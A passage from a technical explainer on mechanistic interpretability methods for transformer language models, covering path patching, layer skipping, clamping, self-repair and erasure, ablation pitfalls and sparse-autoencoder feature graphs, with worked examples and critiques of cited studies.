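Only $x_3$ passes through both layers. To test whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ wrote, researchers take $x_3$ from a different input and the rest from the original. If the output hardly changes, that route is unimportant for these inputs. The number of routes doubles with every step, so GPT-2 small, with 24 attention and MLP steps, has about 16.8 million even without counting heads and token positions separately. In practice, researchers test groups of routes they have reason to think matter.

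One such test concerned induction, a model's ability to continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. For example, after "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the model predicts "bad". In the simplest explanation, one head labels each token with the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses these labels to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. They let only the routes in this explanation carry the original text to the induction heads and fed random text to the others.

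On this scale, 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant, and 100% means it reproduces the model's prediction error on every example. The simplest explanation scored 28.2%. Adding routes through other heads in the first layer raised the score to 48.6%. Both heads in the standard account matter, but much of the influence passed through other routes, even in a model this small.

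Their score averages the absolute size of the changes. Wang and colleagues averaged signed changes instead, so a route that helps on some prompts and hurts on others could appear to have no effect.

### Blocking attention between token positions

Within a forward pass, information can move from one token position to another only through attention. A researcher can therefore block a link by setting to zero the weight that a head at one position gives to an earlier position. All later computations can change in response, so the result is a path-specific effect that covers all routes through the blocked link.

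Attention weights normally add up to 1, so the effect of blocking a link depends on whether we do it before or after the model calculates them. Suppose a head gives three earlier positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we block the largest. If we block it afterwards, the others stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and the head's output shrinks. If we block it beforehand, the model rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4, so the head reads twice as much from positions we didn't mean to alter. We can also keep the weights and replace only what passes along the link with what would have passed on a different prompt.

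Blocking attention can show that a later position depends on information from an earlier one, but not which component put the information there. The information can also reach the later position through another layer or a third position, so a small effect from blocking one link in one layer is weak evidence that the later position does not depend on the earlier one. Blocking the link in many layers at once keeps the information from using the same link in another of those layers, but it can still travel through a third position.

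### Gradients and Jacobians

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another varies slightly, and a Jacobian is a table of these rates for each pair of source and target coordinates. For a layer with update $u_l$, the useful Jacobian is $J_l = \partial u_l / \partial h_l$, the response of the update to a small change in the stream that the layer receives. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) calculates this Jacobian for each layer and each pair of token positions.

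They leave out the residual connection, which would add 1 to every coordinate's effect on itself at the same position, even in a layer that does nothing.

Jacobians can separate direct from total effects. If an earlier layer $s$ adds a small extra vector $\delta$ to the stream, the change in layer $l$'s update is approximately

$$\text{direct: } J_l\,\delta, \qquad \text{total: } J_l\,(I + J_{l-1}) \cdots (I + J_{s+1})\,\delta,$$

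where $I$ stands for the copy that the residual connection carries. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route. In $J_3(I + J_2)\delta$, for example, $J_3\delta$ is what layer 3 reads straight from the stream, and $J_3 J_2\delta$ is what reaches it through layer 2.

Aubry and colleagues use the Jacobians to compute a coupling score, which measures whether two layers respond most strongly to similar directions and write in similar directions. Across more than 30 language models, higher coupling correlated with better benchmark results. But coupling doesn't measure influence, because two layers can respond to the stream in similar ways without either affecting the other.

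Gradients provide a fast way to estimate the effect of patching. A researcher multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to each activation by the difference between that activation's values on two prompts. This takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, regardless of how many components the network has.

The estimate can fail badly when the change is large. Suppose C computes $\tanh(5a)$, which levels off near +1 and −1. At $a = 1$ the curve is almost flat, so the gradient predicts that changing $a$ to −1 will lower $c$ by 0.002, when the true drop is 2.

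Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, tested how the effect of a change grows with its size in Gemma-2-2B, using random token sequences that repeated once. He shrank the initial vector of one token by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and measured how much the stream changed at later positions and layers. Below about 10%, doubling $\varepsilon$ doubled the response. Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL behaved similarly for changes between 0.05% and 5%. Gradients should therefore be a good guide to changes of this size, though Luick did not test ordinary text. Zero ablation of the same vector is a 100% change, well outside that range.

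### Skipping a layer

Csordás and colleagues used interventions to measure the influence of every layer of Llama 3.1 70B on every later one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run a prompt and record the stream $h_l$ at every layer.
2. Run the prompt again but skip layer $s$, so that the next layer receives $h_s$ unchanged. Record the new stream, $\bar h_l$.
3. For each later layer $l$, divide the change in its update by the update's normal size:

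$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

A score of 0 means the later layer adds exactly what it normally would. A score of 1 means the change is as large as the normal update, for example because the update has disappeared. Comparing updates keeps the copied stream out of the score. The score measures a total effect because all the layers between $s$ and $l$ respond to the skip.

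They ran the procedure on ten random GSM8K problems and kept the highest score over all problems and token positions, because some layers may matter only occasionally. Layers in the first half of the model strongly influenced later layers, while those in the second half had little effect on them.

Using the maximum makes low scores more convincing than high ones. A high score could come from a single token, whereas a low score means that no token in any of the ten problems showed a large change. But ten mathematics problems are a narrow sample, so a layer that matters for, say, translation could score low on all of them.

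The scores may be low only because the updates in the second half are small. The measure does not distinguish a small update that later layers use from a large one that they do not use.

In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues measured influence on future tokens only. They picked a position in the text, skipped a layer at every position up to that point, and looked for changes at later positions. Any influence had to reach those positions through attention. Layers in the second half of the network had almost no influence on later positions, apart from a few near the top. They conclude that these layers mostly refine the prediction of the next token and do not compute results that later positions reuse.

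Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave the same result. The pattern was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers also had little influence on one another across positions, and the model seemed to start combining information from earlier tokens only around layer 40. Weak influence in the second half of the network is therefore not a general property of transformers.

**Removing one contribution without letting the change spread.** Another variant measures direct effects. It removes layer $s$'s contribution from the input of a later layer while all the layers in between keep their original updates. The paper prints this as $\bar h_l := h_l - h_s$. But $h_s$ is the whole stream that enters layer $s$, whereas the text describes removing only what the layer added. The formula that matches the description is

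$$\bar h_l := h_l - (h_{s+1} - h_s) \quad \text{for } l > s.$$

The difference is large. In the three-component example, take A as layer 0, so $h_0 = (s, 0, 0, 0)$ and A's update is $(0, a, 0, 0)$:

| What we subtract | B receives | Result for $b$ | C receives | Result for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_0$, as printed | $(0, a, 0, 0)$ | disappears | $(0, a, b, 0)$ | no change |
| A's update | $(s, 0, 0, 0)$ | no change | $(s, 0, b, 0)$ | disappears |

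The printed formula gives exactly the wrong answer, that A influences B and not C. This is probably a notation error, since the paper describes its maps as showing which later layers build on what layer $s$ computed. Anyone reusing the method should check the public code.

The maps for future tokens show a few strong links, often between distant layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these are mechanisms such as induction, in which a later layer uses what an earlier one wrote at a previous token. In Qwen 3 32B, a single layer gathers most of the information from earlier positions, drawing on many previous layers.

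### Holding later components at their original values

An altered update can reach the output through the residual stream alone or through later components that respond to it. Holding later components at their original outputs, often called clamping, separates the two routes. The altered update still travels along the stream, but the clamped components can no longer respond to it. Any effect that remains reached the output through the stream alone, while any effect that disappears depended on the clamped components.

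Guo and colleagues did this after swapping the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP block. They clamped the late attention steps, the late MLP blocks, or both, at the token position where they had made the swap. They then calculated how much of the squared change in the output had gone away:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{clamped}})^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{swapped}})^2\right]}$$

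Clamping both the late MLP blocks and late attention gave 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.86, over 500 pairs of prompts). They attribute 0.57 of this to the MLP blocks alone, 0.17 to attention alone, and 0.08 to the two jointly. The swap therefore affected the answer largely through the late components' response to it.

The remaining share is larger than 0.82 suggests, because the score uses squares. Suppose that in the three-component example the output adds slots 2 and 4, which hold $a$ and $c$. Changing $a$ from +1 to −1 lowers the output from 2 to −2, with half of the drop coming from $a$ itself and half from C's response. If we clamp C, the output falls only to 0. The squared change is then 4 instead of 16, so the score is 0.75 rather than 0.5. By the same reasoning, a score of 0.82 means that a typical change is still about 42% as large as it was without clamping.

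The late components may have responded to the first block's update only indirectly, because earlier components could still change in response to it and pass those changes on. Clamping therefore measures a path-specific effect that covers every route through the late components.

### Feeding random values into a layer

The interventions so far start from a real input and change part of what follows. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, replace a layer's activations entirely. They set every unit in the layer to an independent random value, with all values in its range equally likely, and calculate the mutual information between these values and the next layer's activations. The result is called effective information:

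$$EI = I(L_1 ; L_2) \quad \text{under } do(L_1 = \text{independent uniform noise})$$

Nothing else affects the random values, so any dependence between the layers must come from the connections between them. The total and direct effects are the same because there is only one step from one layer to the next.

This solves the problem that the observational measures could not solve in the three-component example, where $s$, $a$ and $b$ are equal on every real input. If we fill the slots of the stream with independent random values of +1 and −1, slot 2 carries 1 bit of information about $c$ and slots 1 and 3 carry none.

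For a single connection, effective information is highest at a moderate weight. With the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, the peak is at a weight of about 2.72. A much weaker connection barely changes the target, while a much stronger one pushes nearly every value to the top of the range, so that the target no longer indicates the source's value. The largest weights in a network are therefore not necessarily the most influential by this measure.

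Effective information also falls when connections overlap. Suppose two units, each +1 or −1, feed a third that adds them. Each alone would pass on 1 bit. Mattsson and colleagues call the sum of these separate amounts, here 2 bits, the layer's sensitivity. But when the third unit is 0, we can't tell which of the two was positive, so together they pass on only 1.5 bits, and the missing half bit is the layer's degeneracy.

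Mattsson and colleagues tracked these quantities while training very small networks to classify flowers and handwritten digits. Effective information changed most when the networks were learning fastest, and was mostly flat once they began to overfit. For the digits, they had to shrink the images to 5 by 5 pixels and use hidden layers of six units, because the calculation requires an estimate of how often each combination of activations occurs. With eight bins per unit, six units have 262,144 combinations. With the same binning, the number of combinations for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream would be 694 digits long.

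They chose random input because they wanted a measure that does not depend on a dataset. That also means it can differ greatly from a layer's influence on real data. Take a unit that outputs 1 when its input is above a threshold and 0 otherwise:

| Threshold | Random input from 0 to 1 | Real data | Effective information | Information on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above it half the time | never above it | 1 bit | 0 bits |
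| 0.99 | above it 1% of the time | above it half the time | 0.08 bit | 1 bit |

In the first row, the connection could carry information but never does. In the second row, training has placed the threshold where the real data vary, and random input almost never falls near it. The activations of a trained network are also correlated, so independent noise produces many combinations that no real input would. Effective information therefore describes what a layer could transmit, while patching with activations from real prompts shows what it transmits on those prompts.

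Residual connections would also complicate the measurement, and Mattsson and colleagues used networks without them. In a transformer, these connections copy each layer's input into its output, so random values placed in the stream would mostly reappear in the next layer's stream. Effective information would then be high even for a layer that did nothing. The target would have to be the update that the layer adds to the stream.

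## When does an intervention misstate a component's influence?

Suppose two components write the same signal, and a later component needs it from only one of them. Removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the output.

If the later component needs both signals, adding their separate effects instead overstates their combined influence. Removing either signal destroys the output, and removing the other as well does no further damage, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

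| How the output depends on the two signals | Remove one | Remove both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each supplies half | ½ | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides credit among components by averaging the damage from removing each one over every possible order of removal. Where either signal is enough, the first removal does 0 damage and the second does 1, so each component gets ½. Redundant components therefore get credit, whereas single ablation gives them none. But the value is ½ in all three rows, so it can't show which arrangement a network has. We can find out by comparing the effect of removing both components with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. If the joint effect is larger, the components can stand in for each other. If it is smaller, removing either one does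 some of the same damage. If their contributions didn't overlap, the joint effect would equal the sum.

An example of the first kind comes from GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that do most to supply the right name in sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The right name's logit, the score the model converts into a probability, originally exceeded the other name's by 2.57. Removing the three heads reduced this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

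Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the opposite pattern. They studied a small transformer that decides whether a spray of particles produced in a collision came from a top quark. Zeroing two heads in its first layer separately lowered the model's preference for the right answer by amounts that add up to 2.244, while zeroing both together lowered it by only 0.732. The smaller joint effect suggests that the model needs both heads for some of the same work. Rai and Ganguly interpret it as redundancy, with one head partly covering for the other, but that would make the joint effect larger than the sum.

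The figure of 0.732 is also suspicious. The sums that Rai and Ganguly report imply single effects of about 1.51 and 0.73, so removing both heads apparently did exactly as much damage as removing the weaker one alone. The same thing happens in all four pairs of heads that share a layer, and the joint effect always matches that of the head they rank as less important. This looks like a programming error in which ablating a second head in a layer restored the first. Pairs from different layers don't have this problem. Removing the strongest head from each of the first two layers had a joint effect of 2.570, while their separate effects add up to 3.011. This is more credible evidence of overlap, though the overlap is much smaller.

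### Finding a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues prove that scores computed for one component at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a component that does nothing until another fails from one that never does anything. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The number of runs increases only in proportion to the number of heads, whereas testing every combination would be impossible.

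On GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. The ranking was less accurate near the top. On average, only about 56% of the heads ranked at or above a given known backup were themselves known backups.

General damage might also make some heads more important. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the main heads in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed the 16 best matches, known backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, which is no better than chance. They also removed the main heads while keeping the outputs of the heads their method had found at their original values. The right name's lead then fell sharply, which confirms that these heads had been making up for the loss.

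The researcher still has to know the main heads first. If single ablations missed them because they are redundant, the method has no starting point.

### Compensation

When later components change their output to make up for an ablated one, the total effect understates the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the difference with a simple formula:

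$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit. If ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, then compared the drop in the top token's logit with what that layer had contributed to it directly. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

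In one example, removing the attention step in layer 18 caused the attention step in layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together offset about 70% of the loss.

Earlier work on GPT-2 small attributed its backup heads to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might sometimes break components by accident and so favour networks that can tolerate the damage, but they did not test this.

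Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. In several model families, the rest of the model compensated for the removal of many later-layer heads. This compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

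Some of this compensation requires no response from any later head or MLP block. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final Norm scales up everything else in it. If $S$ is the scale before ablation and $S'$ the scale after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

The existing logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution, so a small change in scale can hide a lot. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it:

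| $S/S'$ | Change in the logit when the head is removed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1.02 | −0.31 |
| 1.05 | −0.025 |
| 1.06 | +0.07 |

Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is ablated, Norm makes up for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average in many layers. They consider this estimate rough because they had to cap the share on each token between 0 and 100%. Holding Norm's scale at its original value during the ablation prevents this compensation.

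To correct for the network's compensation, a researcher can clamp all later attention heads and MLP blocks. Comparing the resulting direct effect with the total effect shows how much the network compensated.

### New help or less resistance?

The total effect can be zero for two different reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$ and $f$ is the response of a later component:

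| Later component | Output normally | Output after setting $x$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: $f = -x$ | $u - u = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| Backup: $f = 0$ while $x = u$, otherwise $f = u$ | $u + 0 = u$ | $0 + u = u$ |

A backup component starts contributing when $x$ is removed. In erasure, the later component was already cancelling $x$ and stops once $x$ is gone. Both look like compensation if we compare only the intact network with the ablated one.

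Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is mostly existing opposition that ablation releases. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of its preference for the right verdict. They varied these neurons' signal in steps rather than only removing it. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose $\lambda$, they measured how much each later neuron or other fixed output direction contributed to the verdict.

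A component that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise. The responses instead fitted a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose and $\gamma$ is the strength of the link. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses to within a median of 9% of each direction's range. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1, which worked against the right verdict, to +3.9 over the full range of doses.

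This is good evidence that much of the opposition exists before any ablation, but weaker evidence against backups. Ahmad and colleagues considered only directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of opposing directions may be different elsewhere. They also averaged over prompts, and the average could look like a smooth line even if a component switched on at a different dose on each prompt.

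*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both mechanisms exist. It studies heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text, and compares ablating them fully with removing their output only from the input of selected later heads. Heads that suppress copied tokens contributed more to the answer when they lost this direct input. Backup heads contributed more only after full ablation, so they must respond to something that reaches them by another route.

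In an experiment on name completion, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main heads normally read, and the backups began copying names too. Both groups may respond to the same signal in the stream, with the main heads' output normally suppressing the backups' response. Path patching is the natural way to test this.

### Erasure in the residual stream

Erasure also distorts a popular method that needs no intervention. Because the final residual stream is a sum of updates, a researcher can multiply one component's update by the output weights to get its direct contribution to each logit. This counts everything the component wrote, even if a later component removes it. For example, if a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later head reads that update and subtracts 0.7 in response, the method credits the first head with 1, although its net effect is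 0.3.

In an extreme case, from a four-layer transformer called gelu-4l, one head in the first layer writes a signal that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. Six heads in the third layer together cancel about 90% of that signal by writing its opposite. The cancellation was consistent across 300 prompts of 1,024 tokens.

A common input could produce the opposite signs even if the six heads don't respond to the first one. Researchers tested this by subtracting the first head's output from what the third layer's heads copy. They didn't change the inputs that determine where those heads attend, and every other component still received the original signal. Most of the cancellation disappeared, so the six heads do respond to the signal they remove.

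Direct credit for the first head was badly misleading. After "I went to university at Michigan", the model predicts "State", and the head appeared to contribute substantially to this prediction. But replacing the text that the head read with unrelated text barely changed its apparent contribution, so its output could not have been supplying "State". The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of the other heads that scored highest on these prompts.

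Erasure may be common in much larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of consecutive layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and it went as low as −0.4. If two updates are equally long, −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Updates from layers farther apart were mostly at right angles or in similar directions. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, in the Phi models and early in the training of OLMo 7B, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

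A negative cosine similarity is observational, so it does not prove that one layer reacts to the other. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also intervened on a layer's update and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion to the update's strength.

If layer 10 normally erases part of layer 9's update, then skipping layer 9 changes layer 10's update. A map of influence between layers would correctly show this effect, but the effect does not mean that layer 10 builds on what layer 9 computed. To tell whether it does, a researcher also has to check the direction of the change in layer 10's update.

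### Why networks survive the loss of a layer

Removing a layer from a network without residual connections gives the next layer a kind of input it was never trained on. In a residual network, the next layer still receives the running sum, missing only the removed layer's update.

McGrath and colleagues cite a related explanation from Veit and colleagues, who argued in 2016 that a residual image network behaves like a collection of much shallower networks because the routes through it that matter most are short.

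Removing a step is likely to leave a short route intact, since a route that uses $k$ of the $n$ steps avoids a randomly chosen step with probability $1 - k/n$. In GPT-2 small, which has 24 steps, removing one eliminates half of all routes but only an eighth of those that use three steps. The number of routes lost is only a guide to the damage, because the routes make separate contributions only if every step is linear.

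Language models showed similar robustness in later experiments. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) describes work by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, who deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models kept up to 95% of their original accuracy. The middle layers tolerated both changes well, while the first and last layers were much more sensitive.

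Deleting a middle layer can have a small effect even when the layer contributes a lot, because another layer may duplicate its work or later layers may compensate for its absence. Deleting two layers together tests for duplication. To test for compensation, we can delete one layer and hold the later ones at their original outputs. If this does more damage than deleting the layer alone, the later layers were compensating.

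### Replacement values and scores

Ablation does not always remove a signal. It can reverse or even strengthen it, depending on the replacement value. The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows how. If a neuron's value is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on the matching statement with the opposite answer, replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

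Suppose the neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None (original value) | +1 | +1 |
| Halfway between the two (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the other statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Only the halfway value removes the difference between true and false. Zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, so an average of the two results would misstate the effect on each statement.

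Zero may also be a value that the component never produces, so later layers were not trained on the result. Rushing and Nanda saw one consequence in an attention head of Pythia-160M. Zeroing the head's output reduced the norm of the residual stream on every token they examined, while replacing it with the head's output from other text did so on 91% of them. They recommend avoiding zero ablation for this reason. Using values from real inputs helps, but a real value can still be abnormal in combination with the rest of the stream.

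The score can mislead as well. Researchers often report how much of the gap between an altered and an original run a patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{original} - \text{altered}}$$

In the particle classifier, Rai and Ganguly obtained a recovery of 4.25 for one head, which they identify as the main source of the model's signal. But the average preference for "top quark" was 0.021 in the original run and 0.089 in the altered one. The difference between them, −0.068, is the denominator of the recovery score, so a score of 4.25 corresponds to a shift of only about 0.29. Adding random noise to the particles instead made the model strongly favour the other answer. This reversed the sign of the denominator, so the same shift would get a score with the opposite sign. Reporting the unscaled differences avoids this problem, and a denominator close to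 zero is a reason not to use the ratio.

A component can also have a large effect on a task because it matters to everything the model does. For each of six tasks, Li and Subramani selected the most important heads and MLP blocks, then compared ablating them with ablating random sets of the same size and mix. The selected set did more damage for most tasks. But ablating the set selected for a different task did nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one selection method and 5.4 under another. Comparing with a random set therefore controls for the amount removed but not for general importance, which requires a comparison with a second task.

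The selection method also had a large influence. The two methods' selections for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, measured as a share of the components that either method selected. The overlap was higher, at 56%, between the selections that one of these methods made for two different tasks.

### Directions that the network does not normally use

A researcher can replace a component's value along one direction instead of patching the whole component. This is useful because networks often store a piece of information as a direction that spans many neurons. But this kind of patching can make a direction look important even when the network does not use it.

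A network with three hidden units shows how this happens. Its input $x$ is +1 or −1, and its output should equal $x$:

| Unit | Normal value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 1 |
| 2 | $x$ | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

Only unit 1 contributes to the output. Unit 2 varies with the input, but no later component uses its value, and unit 3 could affect the output but is always 0.

In a run with $x = +1$, the units hold (1, 1, 0). We patch the direction that combines units 2 and 3 equally, using a run with $x = -1$. This replaces their average, ½, with the other run's average, −½, and keeps their difference at 1. The units become (1, 0, −1), and the output is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The patch reverses the output just as patching unit 1 would, although the network never uses unit 3.

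Researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. Some heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and later heads use this to predict the right name. An MLP block between the two groups plays little part in the task. Patching the whole block with its output from a sentence with the opposite order raised the right name's lead by about 0.4, but patching a single direction inside the block, found by an automated search, lowered the lead by about 1.3.

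About half of this direction consisted of activity that the block's output weights ignore, like that of unit 2. This half cannot affect the output on its own, but removing it made the patch about 3.3 times weaker. It carried the information about name order, and the patch used that information to change activity in the other half, which normally varied little with name order.

The patch created a signal that the block does not ordinarily send, so the result doesn't show how the model normally works. Calling it an illusion is arguably still a matter of judgment, because the value along the direction differs between the two kinds of sentence, and changing it changes the answer. That is a fair defence of patching if the aim is to control the model.

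A researcher can check for this by patching the whole component, by measuring whether its output along the relevant direction varies on ordinary inputs, and by repeating the search on a block with random weights. In GPT-2 small, the search found a direction in the random block with an even stronger effect than the one in the real block, so success in the real block was not evidence that it had learned anything about name order. The same kind of search found a direction in the residual stream that acted mainly through the heads known to select the name.

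## When a signal is carried through many layers, which of them use it?

Suppose a model's residual stream carries a signal indicating that the current text is inside brackets, and a researcher deletes this signal from the stream entering layer 5. The signal will then also be missing from the stream entering layer 6. The deletion caused this, but it doesn't show that layer 5 computed anything, because the residual connection normally copies the signal past the layer.

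This kind of copying is transport, and it always happens in a residual network. A layer may also read the signal, which means that the signal affects what the layer adds to the stream. It may also rewrite the signal, which means that the layer's own update strengthens the signal or removes some of it.

Let $d$ be the signal's direction, a vector of length 1, and let $x$ be the signal's strength, so that deleting it subtracts $x\,d$ from the stream. If the layer's update is $u$ normally and $u'$ after the deletion, the signal's strength one layer later changes by

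$$-x + d \cdot (u' - u).$$

The first term is transport, and the architecture alone determines it. The layer reads the signal if $u'$ differs from $u$ in any direction. It rewrites the signal if $d \cdot u$ is not zero. Here is what a researcher would record for a signal of strength 3:

| What the layer does | Update along $d$, normally | Update along $d$, after deletion | Signal one layer later, normally | Signal one layer later, after deletion |
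|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reads it and writes something else | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reads it and strengthens it | +1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Reads it and erases part of it | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Writes the same signal from another source | +1 | +1 | 4 | 1 |

The signal's strength is the same in the first two rows, so tracking it can't distinguish a layer that doesn't use the signal from one that does. The researcher has to record the layer's whole update, because in the second row the update changes in a direction other than the signal's.

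We can test whether a particular layer uses the signal directly by deleting the signal from that layer's input alone and leaving it in the residual stream. Deleting it also changes how normalization rescales the rest of the input, which can be mistaken for the layer using the signal, so we can hold the normalization scale at its original value.

In the three-component example, clearing slot 2 after A has run leaves it empty after B and after C, but only C reads it.

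### Feature graphs of the residual stream

To test for transport, reading and rewriting, researchers need to know which directions to follow. They often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

The forum post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* uses an autoencoder at every layer of the stream to map how signals persist in GPT-2 small. Its author chose one prompt, "Copyright (C", which the model continues with a closing bracket 82.3% of the time. The author then set one feature at a time to zero and recorded how much every feature in the next layer's autoencoder changed. Because autoencoders never rebuild the stream perfectly, the author subtracted only the feature's own contribution and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The final graphs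 show the strongest effects that connect into chains.

Four chains appeared, and each seemed to keep one meaning from layer to layer. One concerned being inside brackets, one concerned acronyms, and two concerned words that begin with C. The author tested each chain by ablating all its features on a new prompt, and compared the result with ablating one arbitrary feature in each of the same layers:

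| Chain | New prompt | Token | Original probability | Drop from ablating the chain | Drop from the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside brackets | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | 42.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | 80.7 points | 1.5 points |
| C-words, shorter chain | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.8 points |
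| C-words, longer chain | the same | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.9 points |

The first two chains clearly matter for the predictions they seem to be about. The evidence for the C-word chains is weaker, because ablating arbitrary features did as much damage to the top prediction. However, ablating the shorter C-word chain made the model end the word with a full stop, whereas after ablating arbitrary features it still tried to complete a word starting with C. The longer chain, which runs through most of the model, showed no such difference from the control.

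Keeping only the features in the graph and ablating everything else wrecked the output, so the chains alone are not enough to produce the predictions.

We can learn little about what the layers do from most of the links in these chains. Transport alone would link two features with the same meaning in neighbouring layers, even if the layer between them did nothing. The post contains a hint of this. When the author scaled one feature up and down, its successor in the next layer responded almost linearly, with a single jump. Copying produces a linear response, and an autoencoder can produce a jump because it sets weak features to zero.

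The ends of a chain are more informative. If a feature appears at one layer with no predecessor, the layer just before it probably wrote the signal, and if a chain stops, a layer may have removed it. The author reads the graphs this way. None of the four chains reached back to the initial token vectors, and the author suspects that attention wrote these signals. But a chain can also stop because the next link was too weak to be included in the graph, or because the next autoencoder splits the same signal among several of its own features. Checking the layer's update can distinguish these cases, because if the layer removed the signal, its update will have a negative component along the signal's direction.

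Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, include the updates from the start. For each feature in the stream after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they look for the most similar direction among the features of the previous stream, of the MLP block's output and of the attention output:

| Similar feature in the previous stream? | Similar feature in an update? | Their interpretation |
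|---|---|---|
| yes | no | carried over unchanged |
| yes | yes | processed by the layer |
| no | yes | new |
| no | no | unexplained |

These categories roughly correspond to transport, rewriting and first writing. Laptev and colleagues checked them against activations by recording which matched features were active at the same time. From about layer 16 of the model's 26, a growing share of features had an active match only in the previous stream, and the share that came only from an MLP block fell after layer 18. Later layers therefore seem to introduce fewer new features.

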